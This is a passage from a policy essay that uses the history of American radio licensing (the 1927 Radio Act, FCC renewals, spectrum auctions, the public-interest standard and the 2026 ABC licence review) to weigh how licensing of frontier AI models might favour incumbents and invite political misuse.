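The 1934 vote to keep the radio provisions is weaker as evidence of motives in 1927. Republicans controlled Congress in 1927 and Democrats controlled it in 1934, when Congress was mainly trying to put radio, telephones and telegraphs under one agency. Leaving the radio provisions alone avoided a fight that might have delayed the whole bill. Congress also kept the provisions that Moss and Fein emphasise, such as the limit on foreign control. A member who feared a radio monopoly could have voted for the 1934 Act because they believed a regulator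 with these powers was better than none. The vote shows that most of Congress was willing to accept the outcome, but it does not show that anyone had planned it.

### Which AI duties cost small developers more

Licensing favoured established radio stations mainly because the commission had only 90 channels and had to compare applicants for them. An AI regulator would not have to choose between companies in this way, because it can set a standard and approve every model that meets it.

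Some of the advantages that licensing gave established radio stations could also apply to established AI developers. A regulator might trust a developer that has tested many models and reported its incidents honestly, and a new company has no such record. Legislators can reduce this advantage by making approval depend on tests of the model and giving little weight to the developer's reputation.

Compliance costs are harder to deal with. Writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor, protecting a model's weights from theft and answering a regulator's questions cost much the same whatever the size of the company. If these duties cost $5 million a year, they would take up 0.05 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10 per cent of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Incident reporting is less of a burden for small firms, because a company with few users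 will usually have fewer incidents to report.

Waiting for approval also costs money. If a regulator takes three months to approve a model, a start-up with enough money for 18 months will have spent a sixth of that money by the time it gets approval. A large company can sell its existing models in the meantime.

Legislators have tried to limit these costs for smaller frontier developers, as California did by setting lighter requirements for them. The original FRONTIER Act covered only developers that spent heavily on AI research and development, and its requirements for audits, risk-management plans and incident reports varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance. By contrast, in 1928 the Federal Radio Commission held a 50-watt station in Nebraska to the same burden of proof as a large one in Chicago.

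Exempting small developers can leave dangerous models uncovered, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Such exemptions work best for duties that mainly produce paperwork. A test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon is worth requiring of any developer whose model might have that ability, and the government could pay for the test if the developer is small.

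### What the companies have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. He said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to shut out competitors. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

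A simple theory of capture does not explain this change of mind well, since OpenAI was still an incumbent in 2025 and had just as much to gain from keeping others out. OpenAI behaved more like the broadcasters, who wanted a regulator but fought the quotas and the engineers' plan. An established company may support licensing in general but oppose it once it sees that its own products might have to wait.

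The companies still differ, and not all of them think the voluntary accord of September 2026 is enough. Some industry leaders have also said publicly that AI development should slow down. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

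American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, but the subscribers will have to show more than similar public statements by several executives, because a court will not infer an agreement from those alone. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a rule that would hurt their rivals, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that antitrust law does not cover genuine lobbying.

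Laboratories therefore risk liability if they privately agree to delay their next models, but not if they persuade Congress to impose the same delay. A company that sincerely wants a pause has good reason to ask for regulation, and so does one that wants protection from competitors. Their requests may look identical, so the contents of a proposed rule are better evidence of its effect than the motives of its supporters.

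### Approval rules and open-weight models

An approval rule could be especially hard on open-weight models, even if it didn't mention them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, add safeguards and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of this, and users can train the safeguards away. A regulator that asked every applicant how it would respond to an incident would therefore approve some hosted models and refuse equally capable open ones.

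Like the commission's preference for well-equipped stations, this is a reasonable criterion that favours one kind of business. The safety argument is stronger than the commission's, however, because a weak radio station could do little permanent harm. A fairer test would be how much a new model adds to what people can already download, since refusing a model protects almost nobody if a comparable one is already public.

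Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which can publish without American permission. A domestic approval rule would therefore burden American developers of open models most, while users could still download foreign ones.

Current AI policy, by contrast, spares small developers a good deal of expense through exemptions for open models. The White House's testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and the EU AI Act excuses open-source developers from some documentation unless their models pose systemic risk. Under the White House exemption, however, a dangerous model may escape testing because its developer released the weights.

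### Concentration before regulation

Supporters of licensing can reply that a handful of companies already led frontier AI before any American statute covered it, because few others could afford the chips, electricity and staff. By contrast, radio had more than 700 stations when the commission first met, many run by shops, churches and colleges, and the commission deliberately reduced their number. A rule that covers only the largest AI developers does not restrict smaller ones.

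This is a good answer while training a frontier model is so expensive. If other methods make training cheaper, as Caputo expects, the same rule could start to keep out companies that would otherwise enter. This effect would be hard to see because companies that never started would not appear at hearings.

Concentration also makes capture easier in two ways. A few companies can agree on what to ask for more easily than 700 stations could, and they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The radio commission relied on borrowed government engineers and outside consultants until August 1928, when it gained an engineering division in the same month that it issued General Order 40. An AI regulator that started without its own testers would also have to borrow them, and most of those available would have worked for the companies it regulated.

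## How hard the rules were to undo

Congress meant the licensing arrangements of 1927 to be temporary. The Federal Radio Commission was to sort out the crowded band within a year and then hand most of its work to the Secretary of Commerce, but it never handed the work over. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inherited its powers in 1934 with no end date and still licenses American stations.

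### The commission's one-year term

In section 5 of the 1927 Act, the U.S. Congress limited the commission to handling revocations, appeals and disputed applications after its first year. The commissioners' pay would then drop from $10,000 a year to $30 for each day worked.

The commission first met on 15 March 1927, and its licensing power was due to expire a year later. Congress did not pass the extension until 28 March 1928, so for thirteen days the law gave that power to Herbert Hoover, who was still secretary of commerce. Another act in March 1929 extended the commission's powers to the end of that year. In December 1929 Hoover, by then president, recommended making the commission permanent, and Congress extended its powers until the law provided otherwise.

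If the commission's term had run out, licensing would have continued under a single cabinet member, which many in Congress had feared in the first place. Members of Congress who disliked the commission therefore had little reason to vote against extending its term, and broadcasters who disliked licensing had no reason to oppose an extension.

The deadline's one real effect was to help Congress change how the commission shared out licences, though it did not lead Congress to abolish the commission. Members from the South and West attached their demand for regional quotas, the Davis Amendment, to the extension bill of March 1928, which Congress felt it had to pass. They would probably have waited longer for a bill of their own. After December 1929 there were no more deadlines to use in this way.

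### Short licences and routine renewal

The 1927 Act also limited every licence to a maximum of three years. The commission could renew a licence only if it found that renewal would serve the public interest, the same finding it had to make for a new station. In practice the two decisions were very different, because the commission could grant a renewal with only a signature, but to refuse one it had to give notice, hold a hearing and defend its decision in court.

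After the early purges, licence renewal became routine. Hazlett (1998) reports in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that regulators revoked only a handful of the thousands of licences they issued. In 1979 the FCC could name only one radio station that had been denied renewal because of its programmes. Commissioner James Quello called the paperwork that stations sent to Washington every three years "ritualistic".

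The best-known exception shows how strongly broadcasters came to rely on renewal. In 1969 the FCC refused to renew the licence of a Boston television station, WHDH, and gave the channel to a challenger. Alarmed broadcasters turned to Congress, and the next year the FCC announced that it would protect any station with a record of substantial service. A court struck that policy down in 1971. In 1996 Congress settled the matter in the stations' favour by lengthening licences to eight years and telling the FCC not to consider rival applicants unless a station had failed to serve the public or seriously broken the rules.

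Short licences still gave the regulator influence. If a station's licence is worth $10 million, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing it costs the owner an expected $100,000, before legal fees. Hazlett argues that this was enough to make owners attentive to what officials wanted. The time limit therefore made stations more obedient, but it did not make their channels more available to anyone else.

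### What happens if nobody acts

An expiry clause makes a rule easier to change when the rule's supporters need a new decision to keep it and its opponents would be content to let it lapse. Neither of the radio clauses met both conditions, and a recent European clause meets neither condition.

| Clause | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Radio commission's one-year term (1927) | Another official takes over licensing |
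| Broadcasting licence of up to three years (1927) | The station must go off the air |
| European Commission's five-year powers to amend parts of the AI Act | The powers continue for another five years |

Officials nearly always renewed broadcasting licences, because letting one lapse would have silenced a station with an audience. The European expiry clause is even weaker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the Commission's powers to amend the AI Act, including the power to update the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Most of these powers last five years from 1 August 2024 and then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either body can already revoke the powers at any time, so the expiry date adds little except a report that the Commission must write nine months beforehand.

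### FM radio and the move of 1945

Edwin Armstrong, an American engineer, patented a practical system of frequency modulation (FM) in 1933. Stations at the time used amplitude modulation (AM), which carries sound by varying the strength of the radio wave. Lightning and electric motors also change the strength of the signal, which listeners hear as crackle. FM varies the frequency instead, so a receiver can ignore changes in strength. But each FM channel took up 200 kHz instead of 10. The original broadcasting band, with its 96 AM channels, had room for fewer than five FM channels, so FM needed a band of its own.

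The FCC gave FM a band between 42 and 50 megahertz (MHz), enough for 40 channels, and commercial service began in January 1941. The war soon halted production of radio sets. In June 1945 the FCC moved FM to a band starting at 88 MHz. The roughly 400,000 receivers already sold could not tune to it, and about 50 stations had to replace their transmitters. The FCC kept the old band open for a few years to ease the change, but few buyers want a radio for a service that will soon close.

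The FCC said it moved FM because its engineers predicted that when sunspots were numerous, the upper atmosphere would reflect signals between 42 and 50 MHz and cause interference between distant stations. Armstrong disputed the forecast, and the industry's own engineering panel had wanted FM to stay roughly where it was. The FCC then gave most of the vacated band to television, which is more vulnerable to such interference than FM. Many writers have concluded that RCA, which had invested heavily in television, got its way. That is plausible but unproven. The new band had more than twice as many channels, and most of the world now uses it for FM, so the move was not a bad choice in the long run.

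The move was one of several things that held FM back. Commercial FM stations still grew in number to more than 700 by 1950, then fell to about 530 in 1957. Owners of AM stations held many of the FM licences, and the FCC let them broadcast the same programmes on both, so listeners had little reason to buy a new set. Meanwhile, most of the industry's money was going into television. In the mid-1960s the FCC began to limit the duplication of programmes in larger cities. FM stations developed their own programmes, and their audience overtook AM's in the late 1970s, about 45 years after Armstrong's patents.

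An international conference in 1948 left West Germany with few good AM frequencies, so its broadcasters turned to FM and built a national network within a few years. The technology was evidently ready, but American listeners already had a good AM service, and most of the companies able to offer them something better owned part of that service.

The 1934 Act let the FCC open a band, close it and open another without asking Congress, so the law was not the obstacle here. The FCC caused the disruption of 1945 and allowed the duplication of programmes, and the established stations took advantage of both. FM is therefore an awkward case for anyone who wants early rules to be flexible. The FCC changed its rule after only four and a half years. The people who had relied on the rule were mostly newcomers, and the FCC did not ask the owners of AM stations to move.

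### Why auctions took 67 years

Hazlett counts 67 years between the Radio Act of 1927 and the first auction of FCC licences in 1994. In 1928 a trade journal had already proposed charging stations a fee and using the money to compensate those that the radio commission was about to close. In 1929, at the Senate's request, the commission drew up a scale of fees based on power and hours of operation. A bill for licence fees passed the House in 1932 but went no further.

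These proposals were for fees, which would have left officials to choose the licensees. Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed auctions in 1951. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, dismissed the idea as one that economists "amuse themselves" with. Ronald Coase found this reply so weak that it helped convince him Herzel was right, and he made the full case for auctions in 1959. Later the FCC, the Commerce Department and presidents of both parties asked for some power to charge. The FCC imposed fees on its own authority in the early 1970s, but the courts ruled that no statute allowed them, and it had to return the money.

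By 1981 the FCC had to choose among applicants for more than 1,400 mobile telephone licences, two for each of 734 local markets. It asked Congress to allow auctions, but Congress authorised lotteries instead. The FCC received almost 400,000 applications, many from firms set up only to enter the draw. Winners could and did sell their licences at once. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the process, and that the Treasury lost several times as much.

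Hazlett considers three explanations for the delay. Coase's is that legislators had never seriously considered using prices. This fits 1927 poorly and doesn't fit the 1980s at all, since by then officials were proposing auctions nearly every year. Defenders of the old system argued that a regulator could not secure public service from stations that had bought their channels. Hazlett replies that a government can write any duty into a licence before selling it, and that the hearings had not produced much public service.

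Hazlett's own explanation starts from the American constitution, which bars Congress from telling newspapers what to print. In the Red Lion case of 1969, the Supreme Court allowed more control over broadcasters because far more people wanted licences than could have them. Free licences keep that demand high. Hazlett argues that if the government sold channels to the highest bidder, broadcasters would have a better claim to be treated like newspapers, and politicians would lose influence over the news coverage their careers depend on. He compares politicians to the organisers of a famous college football game who price the tickets too low, which loses the association money but earns favours for the person who hands out the tickets.

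The theory explains well which licences Congress kept free. In 1967 broadcasting was about six times as large as mobile radio by the FCC's measure of costs. By 1990 the licences for mobile telephones in metropolitan areas were worth about $80 billion, compared with $11.5 billion for all radio and television licences. Telephone companies do not cover elections, so politicians risked little by selling their licences. When Congress authorised auctions in August 1993, it excluded broadcasting and the renewal of existing licences. The first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten paging licences in 47 rounds of bidding. By April 1996 winning bids totalled more than $20 billion, although some bidders later failed to pay.

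The theory explains less well why the change came in 1993. Hazlett lists five reasons, including the budget deficit, preferences for small firms and a recent law that had left broadcasters owing Congress a favour. With so many causes for one event, it is hard to tell which mattered. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible, had protested in 1991 that auctions would favour the richest bidders, yet he supported them two years later under a president of his own party. His reversal looks more like ordinary partisanship than a defence of influence over the news.

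Broadcasters kept their exemption from auctions when it was worth most. The FCC planned to give every existing television station a second channel for digital broadcasts, and estimates at the time put the value of these channels at between $12.5 billion and $70 billion. In July 1996 the House voted 408 to 16 against a proposal to auction them. Congress extended auctions to new commercial stations in 1997, but existing stations still renew their licenses without bidding.

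The statute was the obstacle to auctions, though not to FM. The regulator wanted to change the system but needed Congress to do it, and the congressional committees that oversaw broadcasting had reasons to leave it alone. The established stations mattered because they could defend an existing law, which is much easier than passing a new one.

### What the system delivered

A rule may last for decades because it is a good one, and the licensing system had successes. By 1940 more than four in five American households owned a radio. The number of AM stations more than doubled between 1945 and 1950, with far less interference than in 1926. Owners could sell their stations, so a licence often ended up with whoever would pay most for it, much as it would have after an auction. Mobile telephones also spread quickly once the FCC licensed them.

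The harm is harder to see because it consists largely of delay and lost revenue. Hazlett blames the FCC for delaying mobile telephones by more than a decade before 1981. Once the service began, the lotteries scattered the licences among so many small holders that companies spent perhaps $1 billion on brokers to assemble national networks. Nobody knows how much sooner FM or mobile telephones would have spread under private property rights, which might also have caused delays. The evidence that the system was hard to change is stronger than the evidence that it served listeners badly.

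### How fast AI rules have changed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with many of Biden's other measures. Because Biden had relied partly on emergency economic powers, Trump had to notify Congress of the revocation, but he did not need its approval. He notified Congress in March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

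Policy then moved partway back. On 2 June 2026, less than 17 months after the revocation, Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach and notes that Trump had recently backed away from a similar order. On 29 September, the White House unveiled another order, on "super intelligence", together with the companies' voluntary accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

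Some of Biden's policy survived the revocation of his executive order because it was also established elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute, which his administration set up in the Commerce Department to test models, remained, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California's SB 53 also kept the order's compute threshold.

The European Union had to pass a new law to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Parliament agreed in June, and the law firm Garrigues notes that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied.

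The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The delay was mostly because the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard and were still preparing the others.

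Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time. She is right that most of the high-risk duties were postponed unchanged, and if the remaining standards are late again, legislators may face the same choice in 2027. But the regulation also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers of inspection.

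The delay also did not affect the duties on frontier developers. Those have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Part of the postponement will be difficult to reverse, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design. Until then, the maker may keep selling new copies. The only exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Each month of delay therefore adds exempt products. Their makers will have a valuable position to defend, as radio stations did when long service counted in their favour.

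### Orders, statutes and agencies

Governments changed these AI rules while they were still new, so we cannot tell from them how hard such rules would be to change after twenty years. More important than their age is that Biden's order, unlike a radio licence, imposed a duty on a few companies and gave nobody anything to lose when it ended. Radio licences were valuable, and by the end of 1927 there were hundreds of owners who would fight to keep theirs. A reporting duty is likely to stay easy to repeal whatever its legal form, because it creates no scarce permission that its holders would soon defend.

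An executive order suits an early rule that officials need at once and can accept losing. It can start a testing programme or collect information. It works poorly for rules that require companies to invest for years, because they may reasonably expect the next president to cancel it. If that happens, the developers that complied most slowly will have saved the most money.

Statutes last longer, and how hard they are to change depends on the legislature. The EU took just over eight months to postpone its duties, with a deadline approaching and the Commission, Parliament and governments broadly in agreement. Congress took decades to allow auctions, because no deadline forced a vote and a few committee chairs could block one. An expiry date in the statute might have made Congress consider auctions sooner, but only if it could have let free licensing lapse without shutting down the stations.

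The usual argument for letting an agency set the details is that it can revise its rules without waiting for the legislature. The FCC's treatment of FM shows that such revisions can be costly for those who invested under the old rules. An AI agency that changed its tests every year would keep up with the technology, but each change would add another fixed cost for small developers. Notice periods and compensation for stranded investments would reduce that burden. To decide which changes are worth making, the agency would also need a clearer standard than the undefined one Congress gave the radio commission.

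## What the public-interest standard came to mean

Congress never defined the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" that radio licences had to serve. In the sixteen years after 1927, regulators and the courts extended the phrase beyond radio engineering to programmes, contracts with networks and fairness between states. It is still the test for American broadcasting licences. In April 2026 the FCC relied on it to call in the licences of eight ABC television stations years early.

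### Rules and standards

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrow sense, for a command whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance. With a standard, an official or judge supplies much of the content later, when applying it to what somebody has done. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Radio law had both a rule against drifting more than half a kilocycle off a station's frequency and a public-interest standard, which a station that played a lot of phonograph records might or might not fail.

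Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares what the two cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to study the problem first. A standard costs more to use, because people must guess how officials will apply it and officials must work out the answer in each case. People are also more likely to obey a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Rules therefore suit conduct that comes up often. Suppose a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $20,000 each time somebody applies it. It becomes the cheaper choice once the number of cases passes

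$2 million ÷ $20,000 = 100

The radio commission had to judge about 700 stations, at first several times a year, and that workload alone was a good reason to turn its standard into rules. It did so for frequencies and power but hardly at all for programmes.

A standard is attractive when a technology is new because legislators can pass it before they know enough to write a rule. But its effect depends on what later officials want, and legislators cannot know who those officials will be.

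### Where the phrase came from

Kahn notes in *Documents of American Broadcasting* that the phrase came from public utility law. Since 1920 a railway had needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before it could build a new line. That test was fairly definite, since officials could estimate whether there was enough traffic for another line. Radio officials had to choose between stations that all had listeners, and they could not use traffic figures to decide whether a concert was worth more than a sermon.

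Brotman (2017), in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, repeats a story that the standard's drafters were deadlocked until a young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, suggested the wording. The story explains at most the final wording, because the National Association of Broadcasters had already proposed "convenience and necessity" in 1925.

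Brotman found no definition of the standard in the records of Congress, which probably had several reasons for leaving it undefined. Religious, educational and labour groups had wanted stations to sell time to anyone who asked, while commercial broadcasters wanted to choose their own programmes. Congress let the broadcasters choose and gave them a public duty in return, and defining that duty precisely might have reopened the argument. Congress also needed some standard in the Act, because under the constitution it cannot hand over its powers without guidance. One commentator whom Brotman quotes thought the phrase meant about as little as it could while still meeting that requirement.

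Justice Felix Frankfurter gave a more flattering explanation in 1943, writing that a detailed list would have frozen the commission's powers while radio was changing quickly. That is a good reason for a broad standard, but he gave it sixteen years after the Radio Act passed, and the need for a compromise explains the lack of detail at least as well.

Congress did set one limit in Section 29 of the 1927 Act, which denied the commission any "power of censorship" and forbade it to interfere with free speech. This made the public-interest standard difficult to apply, since a station serves the public mainly through its programmes.

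### The commission's first principles

At the General Order 32 hearings of July 1928, broadcasters demanded a definition of the public interest. The commission answered in August that no definition could cover every case and that the Supreme Court would probably define the term gradually. It then published some principles, too late to help the stations that had just defended themselves at the hearings.

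Several of the principles concerned engineering. For example, a station of 500 watts or more should not put its transmitter in a crowded neighbourhood, and every station needed equipment to keep its frequency steady. Others concerned programmes. The commission disapproved of stations in large cities that mostly played phonograph records, because listeners could buy the same records. It also objected to irregular schedules, to rival broadcasters who abused each other on the air, and to advertisements that quoted prices. It cited thousands of letters of complaint about these advertisements, but conceded that listeners in Iowa seemed to like them.

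In 1929 the commission went further in a case brought by the Great Lakes Broadcasting Company. It compared a station to an electricity company, which owes a duty to its customers, rather than a telephone company, which must carry everybody's messages. It concluded that each station should offer a "well-rounded" mixture of music, religion, education, news and discussion, and let opposing views compete. Kahn sees this as the beginning of the Fairness Doctrine, the later rule that stations must present both sides of public controversies.

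The commission also said there was no room for every school of thought to have its own station. It called stations that promoted a particular doctrine "propaganda stations", adding that it meant no insult, and said they should ordinarily get less desirable channels than general stations. Advertisers also used stations for private ends, but the commission tolerated this because they paid for the programmes. By treating commercial stations as neutral and church stations as partisan, it put churches at a disadvantage without having to object to any particular creed.

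### Brinkley and Shuler

John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who had bought his degrees, grew rich by implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their virility. He also controlled KFKB, one of the most popular radio stations in the country. For three half-hours a day he answered letters on the air from patients he had never met. On 1 April 1930 he prescribed for 44 of them and told 34 to buy his numbered medicines from druggists who paid fees on the sales. The station took in $37,901 in three months, all but $3,545 from the druggists' association and Brinkley's hospital.

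The commission voted three to two against renewing KFKB's licence. It found that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station for his own benefit. Brinkley called the decision censorship. In February 1931 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because the commission had not examined any programme before its broadcast and had only considered what the station had already done. The court confirmed that the commission could consider past programmes when deciding on renewals. Brinkley went on broadcasting to Americans from Mexico for another decade.

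Few people would now defend Brinkley's prescriptions, but the court soon applied the same reasoning to a preacher's opinions. Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his church's station, KGEF, to accuse judges of immorality and attack the Catholic Church. He once said he would reveal damaging information about a prominent man, whom he didn't name, unless he received $100. Several people sent money. Courts had twice convicted him of using his broadcasts to try to obstruct justice. An examiner heard the evidence and recommended renewing the station's license, but the commission refused.

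The appeals court upheld the refusal in November 1932. It held that Shuler remained free to criticise anyone but had no right to do so over a licensed station, and that the government owed him nothing for the loss of his licence because a licence was only a permission. The case confirmed that the commission could constitutionally close a station because of its owner's attacks on people and institutions.

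Some of Shuler's conduct would have counted against him under almost any test. But the court also worried about broadcasts that "inspire political distrust and civic discord", which could describe much honest journalism. The year before, in Near v. Minnesota, the Supreme Court had ruled that a state could not shut down a newspaper for printing scandalous attacks on officials, so Shuler could probably have kept a newspaper if he had owned one.

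### Stations that had broken no rule

WIBO in Chicago had been on the air since 1925. It employed 55 people, had cost its owners about $346,000 and shared 560 kHz with WPCC, a church station. WJKS, in the steel town of Gary, Indiana, applied for that frequency. WJKS broadcast in several languages to a region of 800,000 people, 60 per cent of them born abroad, but its signal suffered interference as close as three miles from the transmitter.

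The commission gave WJKS the frequency and closed both Chicago stations. Illinois was 55 per cent over its quota under the Davis Amendment and Indiana was 22 per cent under. Listeners in Chicago could hear similar network and religious programmes on other stations. The appeals court called the decision arbitrary because the Chicago stations had served the public at least as well as WJKS.

In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court restored the commission's decision. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that station owners had invested knowing that Congress could regulate them. The ruling confirmed that the commission could close a station that had done nothing wrong if another would make better use of the channel. Hughes added that the standard did not give the commission unlimited power and that existing stations must not become "the victims of official favoritism". Long service therefore did not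 always protect a station, although WIBO might have survived if Congress had not set regional quotas.

The FCC next extended the standard to the networks, which it did not license. In 1941, to loosen the networks' control over their affiliates, it announced that it would refuse a licence to any station that signed certain contracts with them, such as one that stopped the station from taking another network's programmes. The networks challenged the policy and lost by five votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943).

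The networks had argued that the FCC was a kind of traffic officer, there to prevent interference. Frankfurter replied that the law also gave it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". He declined to consider whether the network rules were wise, since Congress had left that to the FCC. The decision confirmed that the FCC could use licences to change business practices that the statute did not mention. As a result, NBC sold one of its two networks, which became ABC.

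Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that such a large power needed a clear mandate from Congress. He pointed to Europe, where governments had shown that radio could be an instrument of oppression. The National Association of Broadcasters complained in its *NAB 1943 Special Legislative Bulletins* (1943) that the FCC now had "complete control" of broadcasting. That was an exaggeration, because the U.S. Supreme Court had said that Congress did not authorise the FCC to choose between applicants by "their political, economic or social views", and that a case about such a choice would be "wholly different".

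### Pressure without a refusal

After 1943 the FCC rarely refused to renew a licence because of a station's programmes. Kahn describes a subtler method, "regulation by raised eyebrow", in which a commissioner's speech or a proposed rule was enough to make stations change what they broadcast. Presidents also saw that they could use licensing to put pressure on broadcasters. In September 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, challengers, including some of his supporters, applied for the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both after a long and expensive defence.

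The current dispute with ABC resembles that one. In February 2025 the FCC invited comments on a complaint that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris. That September its chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that stations might face consequences for carrying a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his show off the air for several days. On 27 April 2026 President Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke. The next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for renewal by 28 May, at least two years early, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026).

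The FCC instead cited its existing investigation into whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's owner, amounted to unlawful discrimination. NTD's *FCC Orders Early Review of Disney’s ABC Station Licenses* (2026) quotes the order as finding early renewal essential under the "public interest standard". Demands for early renewal are extremely rare and almost never involve network-owned stations, according to TV Technology's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026).

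On 28 May, the day the applications were due, the FCC (2026) issued a notice reminding all broadcasters of their public-interest obligations and encouraging them to review their operations. The FCC argued that the government gives one company free use of a channel and keeps everyone else off it, so the company owes the public something in return. It listed what a station risks if it fails to meet its obligations, including fines, a shorter licence, an early renewal and a hearing. The FCC relied on the 1943 ruling several times and called its own mandate "expansive", but left out Frankfurter's warning about political views and acknowledged the limits of its authority in only half a sentence.

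In June, Carr said that all options were still open (Shepardson (2026), *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review*). Conservative groups then asked the FCC to deny the renewals, accusing ABC of political and other bias (MediaPost (2026), *Conservative Groups Ask FCC To Deny ABC License Renewals*). On 30 July, ABC asked the FCC to drop the review. By then, the stations' communities had sent more than 140,000 comments supporting them, according to Patton (2026), *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review*. ABC had urged its viewers to write, so the number reflects its reach more than public opinion.

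ABC calls the review retaliation for its programmes' content and a warning to every other media company. Carr replies that broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people" and that the FCC is restoring their side of it. The two sides also dispute whether *The View*, an ABC talk show, must give rival candidates equal time. Carr wants it to, although the FCC exempted it as a news programme in 2002 (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

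The discrimination inquiry was under way before the joke, so the FCC did not invent it in response. But the order came a day after the president's demand, and he had repeatedly called for ABC to lose its licences, which makes the charge of retaliation hard to dismiss. Refusing renewal would be difficult because Congress strengthened existing stations' protection in 1996, but the FCC can apply pressure without going that far. ABC must pay lawyers and live with the uncertainty, and other broadcasters can see the consequences of offending the administration.

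### The case for a broad standard

Harold Feld, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, defends the standard as a way for regulators to deal with changes that Congress could not foresee. A civil rights case from the 1960s supports him. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, had kept civil rights views off the air and served its black viewers badly. No specific rule dealt with this, but a church group and local residents argued that such a station did not serve the public interest. In 1969 the appeals court took away its licence. The standard worked in this case because viewers and judges overruled the FCC, which had twice voted to renew the licence. The FCC cited the same decision in its May 2026 notice to show how much it may demand of broadcasters.

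Critics object that a phrase with so many uses gives no guidance. Coase complained in 1959 that it had no definite meaning and that the FCC's inconsistent decisions had kept it from acquiring one. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, thought the FCC picked its criteria to suit each case. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, called the public interest "a pretty malleable concept" shortly before he left office, according to Brotman. Thomas Hazlett's theory of a bargain between stations and politicians may also explain why Congress never tightened the phrase. Established stations could tolerate a vague duty that the FCC seldom enforced, and politicians kept a threat they could use when needed.

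Both sides are describing how open-ended the phrase "public interest" is. Because of that, judges could use it against a segregationist station, and the FCC can now use it against a network that employs a comedian the president dislikes. The statute's text gives no way to separate the uses people approve of from the others.

### A public-interest test for AI

Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power today by letting it block any frontier model whose release was against the public interest. Congress would not first have to agree on which risks matter most. The law would cover dangers nobody had thought of, and it would not go out of date as compute thresholds have.

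A later administration could also use a vague licensing test to refuse a model whose answers on immigration or abortion it disliked, or one that questioned official health advice. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a test of "ideological neutrality". That order covers only government purchases, but a licensing regulator could impose such a preference on everybody.

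The danger would be greater than in radio because approval would come before release. The court in Brinkley's case found no censorship because the commission had looked only at past broadcasts. An AI regulator would examine a model's answers before the public saw any of them. American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects those answers, so Congress should not count on judges to add limits that it leaves out of the law.

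### Limits that Congress could write in

Congress could replace the general test with a list of harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. The past decisions give some idea of what such a list would exclude.

| Decision | Main grounds | Would a list of serious safety harms cover it? |
|---|---|---|
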